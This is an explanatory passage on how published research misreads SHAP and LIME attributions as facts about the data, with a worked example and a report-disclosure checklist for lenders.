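Another misreading, common in published research, is to treat explanations of a model as findings about the data. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used one of them. Of these, 42 percent made this mistake. One claimed that SHAP values reveal what satisfies hotel guests and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

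Such a conclusion requires the explanation to be right about the model and the model to be right about the world. A perfect explanation ensures only the first. The lasso in the leukaemia example could drop an influential gene, however accurately it was explained.

Ragodos and colleagues also ran simulations in which the true relationship was linear. Even with independent features and accurate models, SHAP and LIME often gave features the wrong sign or order compared with their true effects, and the results worsened as the number of features grew. SHAP's errors arise partly because it makes comparisons with the average, which can give a negative value to a feature with a positive effect.

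This is a harsh test of SHAP because it equates the sign of a single value with the direction of an effect. A reader of a summary plot would get the direction right. But some papers do make the inference being tested. Ragodos and colleagues found papers that reported a positive effect on the outcome because a feature's score was positive. Sarpong and Commey list a similar claim from applied papers, that raising a feature by one unit changes the prediction by the amount of its score. For the model $3x_1+x_2$ at the input (1, 0), this would mean that raising $x_2$ by one unit lowers the prediction by 0.5, but the prediction rises by 1.

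Combining SHAP and LIME explanations of the same model did not solve the problem. Averaging explanations over many accurate models was more promising, but Ragodos and colleagues still advise researchers to use explanations only to suggest hypotheses, which should be tested separately.

### What a report should disclose

Many of these misreadings are easier to catch if a report states what its numbers are. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use feature attributions, which they describe as a proposal and not an agreed standard. Five disclosures matter most for a report that combines local and global SHAP. A lender's report might make them like this:

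| Disclosure | Example | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | Marginal SHAP, with all unknown features drawn from one row | Whether an unused feature can get credit |
| Reference data | 1,000 applicants drawn at random from the training data | Whom the explanation compares the applicant with |
| Output scale | Log-odds of default | Whether the local and global values share a unit |
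| Summary statistic | Mean absolute SHAP value over all applicants last year | Whether rare, large effects could be hidden |
| Faithfulness test | Error in predicting the effect of realistic changes to one feature | Whether the values describe the model's response to those changes |

The full checklist also includes the definition of each feature, the number of samples, the random seeds and any known weaknesses in the setting. In one worked example for a credit model, Sarpong and Commey disclose that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and warn that this affects the scores.

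The faithfulness test needs the most detail. The checklist calls for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, but a team could satisfy the first with a removal test that fills in missing features exactly as SHAP does. The report should therefore name the target, either the input-output function or the internal computation, and describe the changes the team made and the size of the errors. It should give results for both the global summary and individual predictions. The checklist also calls for a list of the axioms the method satisfies, and the report should make clear which apply only to the local values.

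The checklist does not cover how explanations affect decisions. A bank that claims SHAP helps its analysts should report how accurate their decisions were with and without the explanations.
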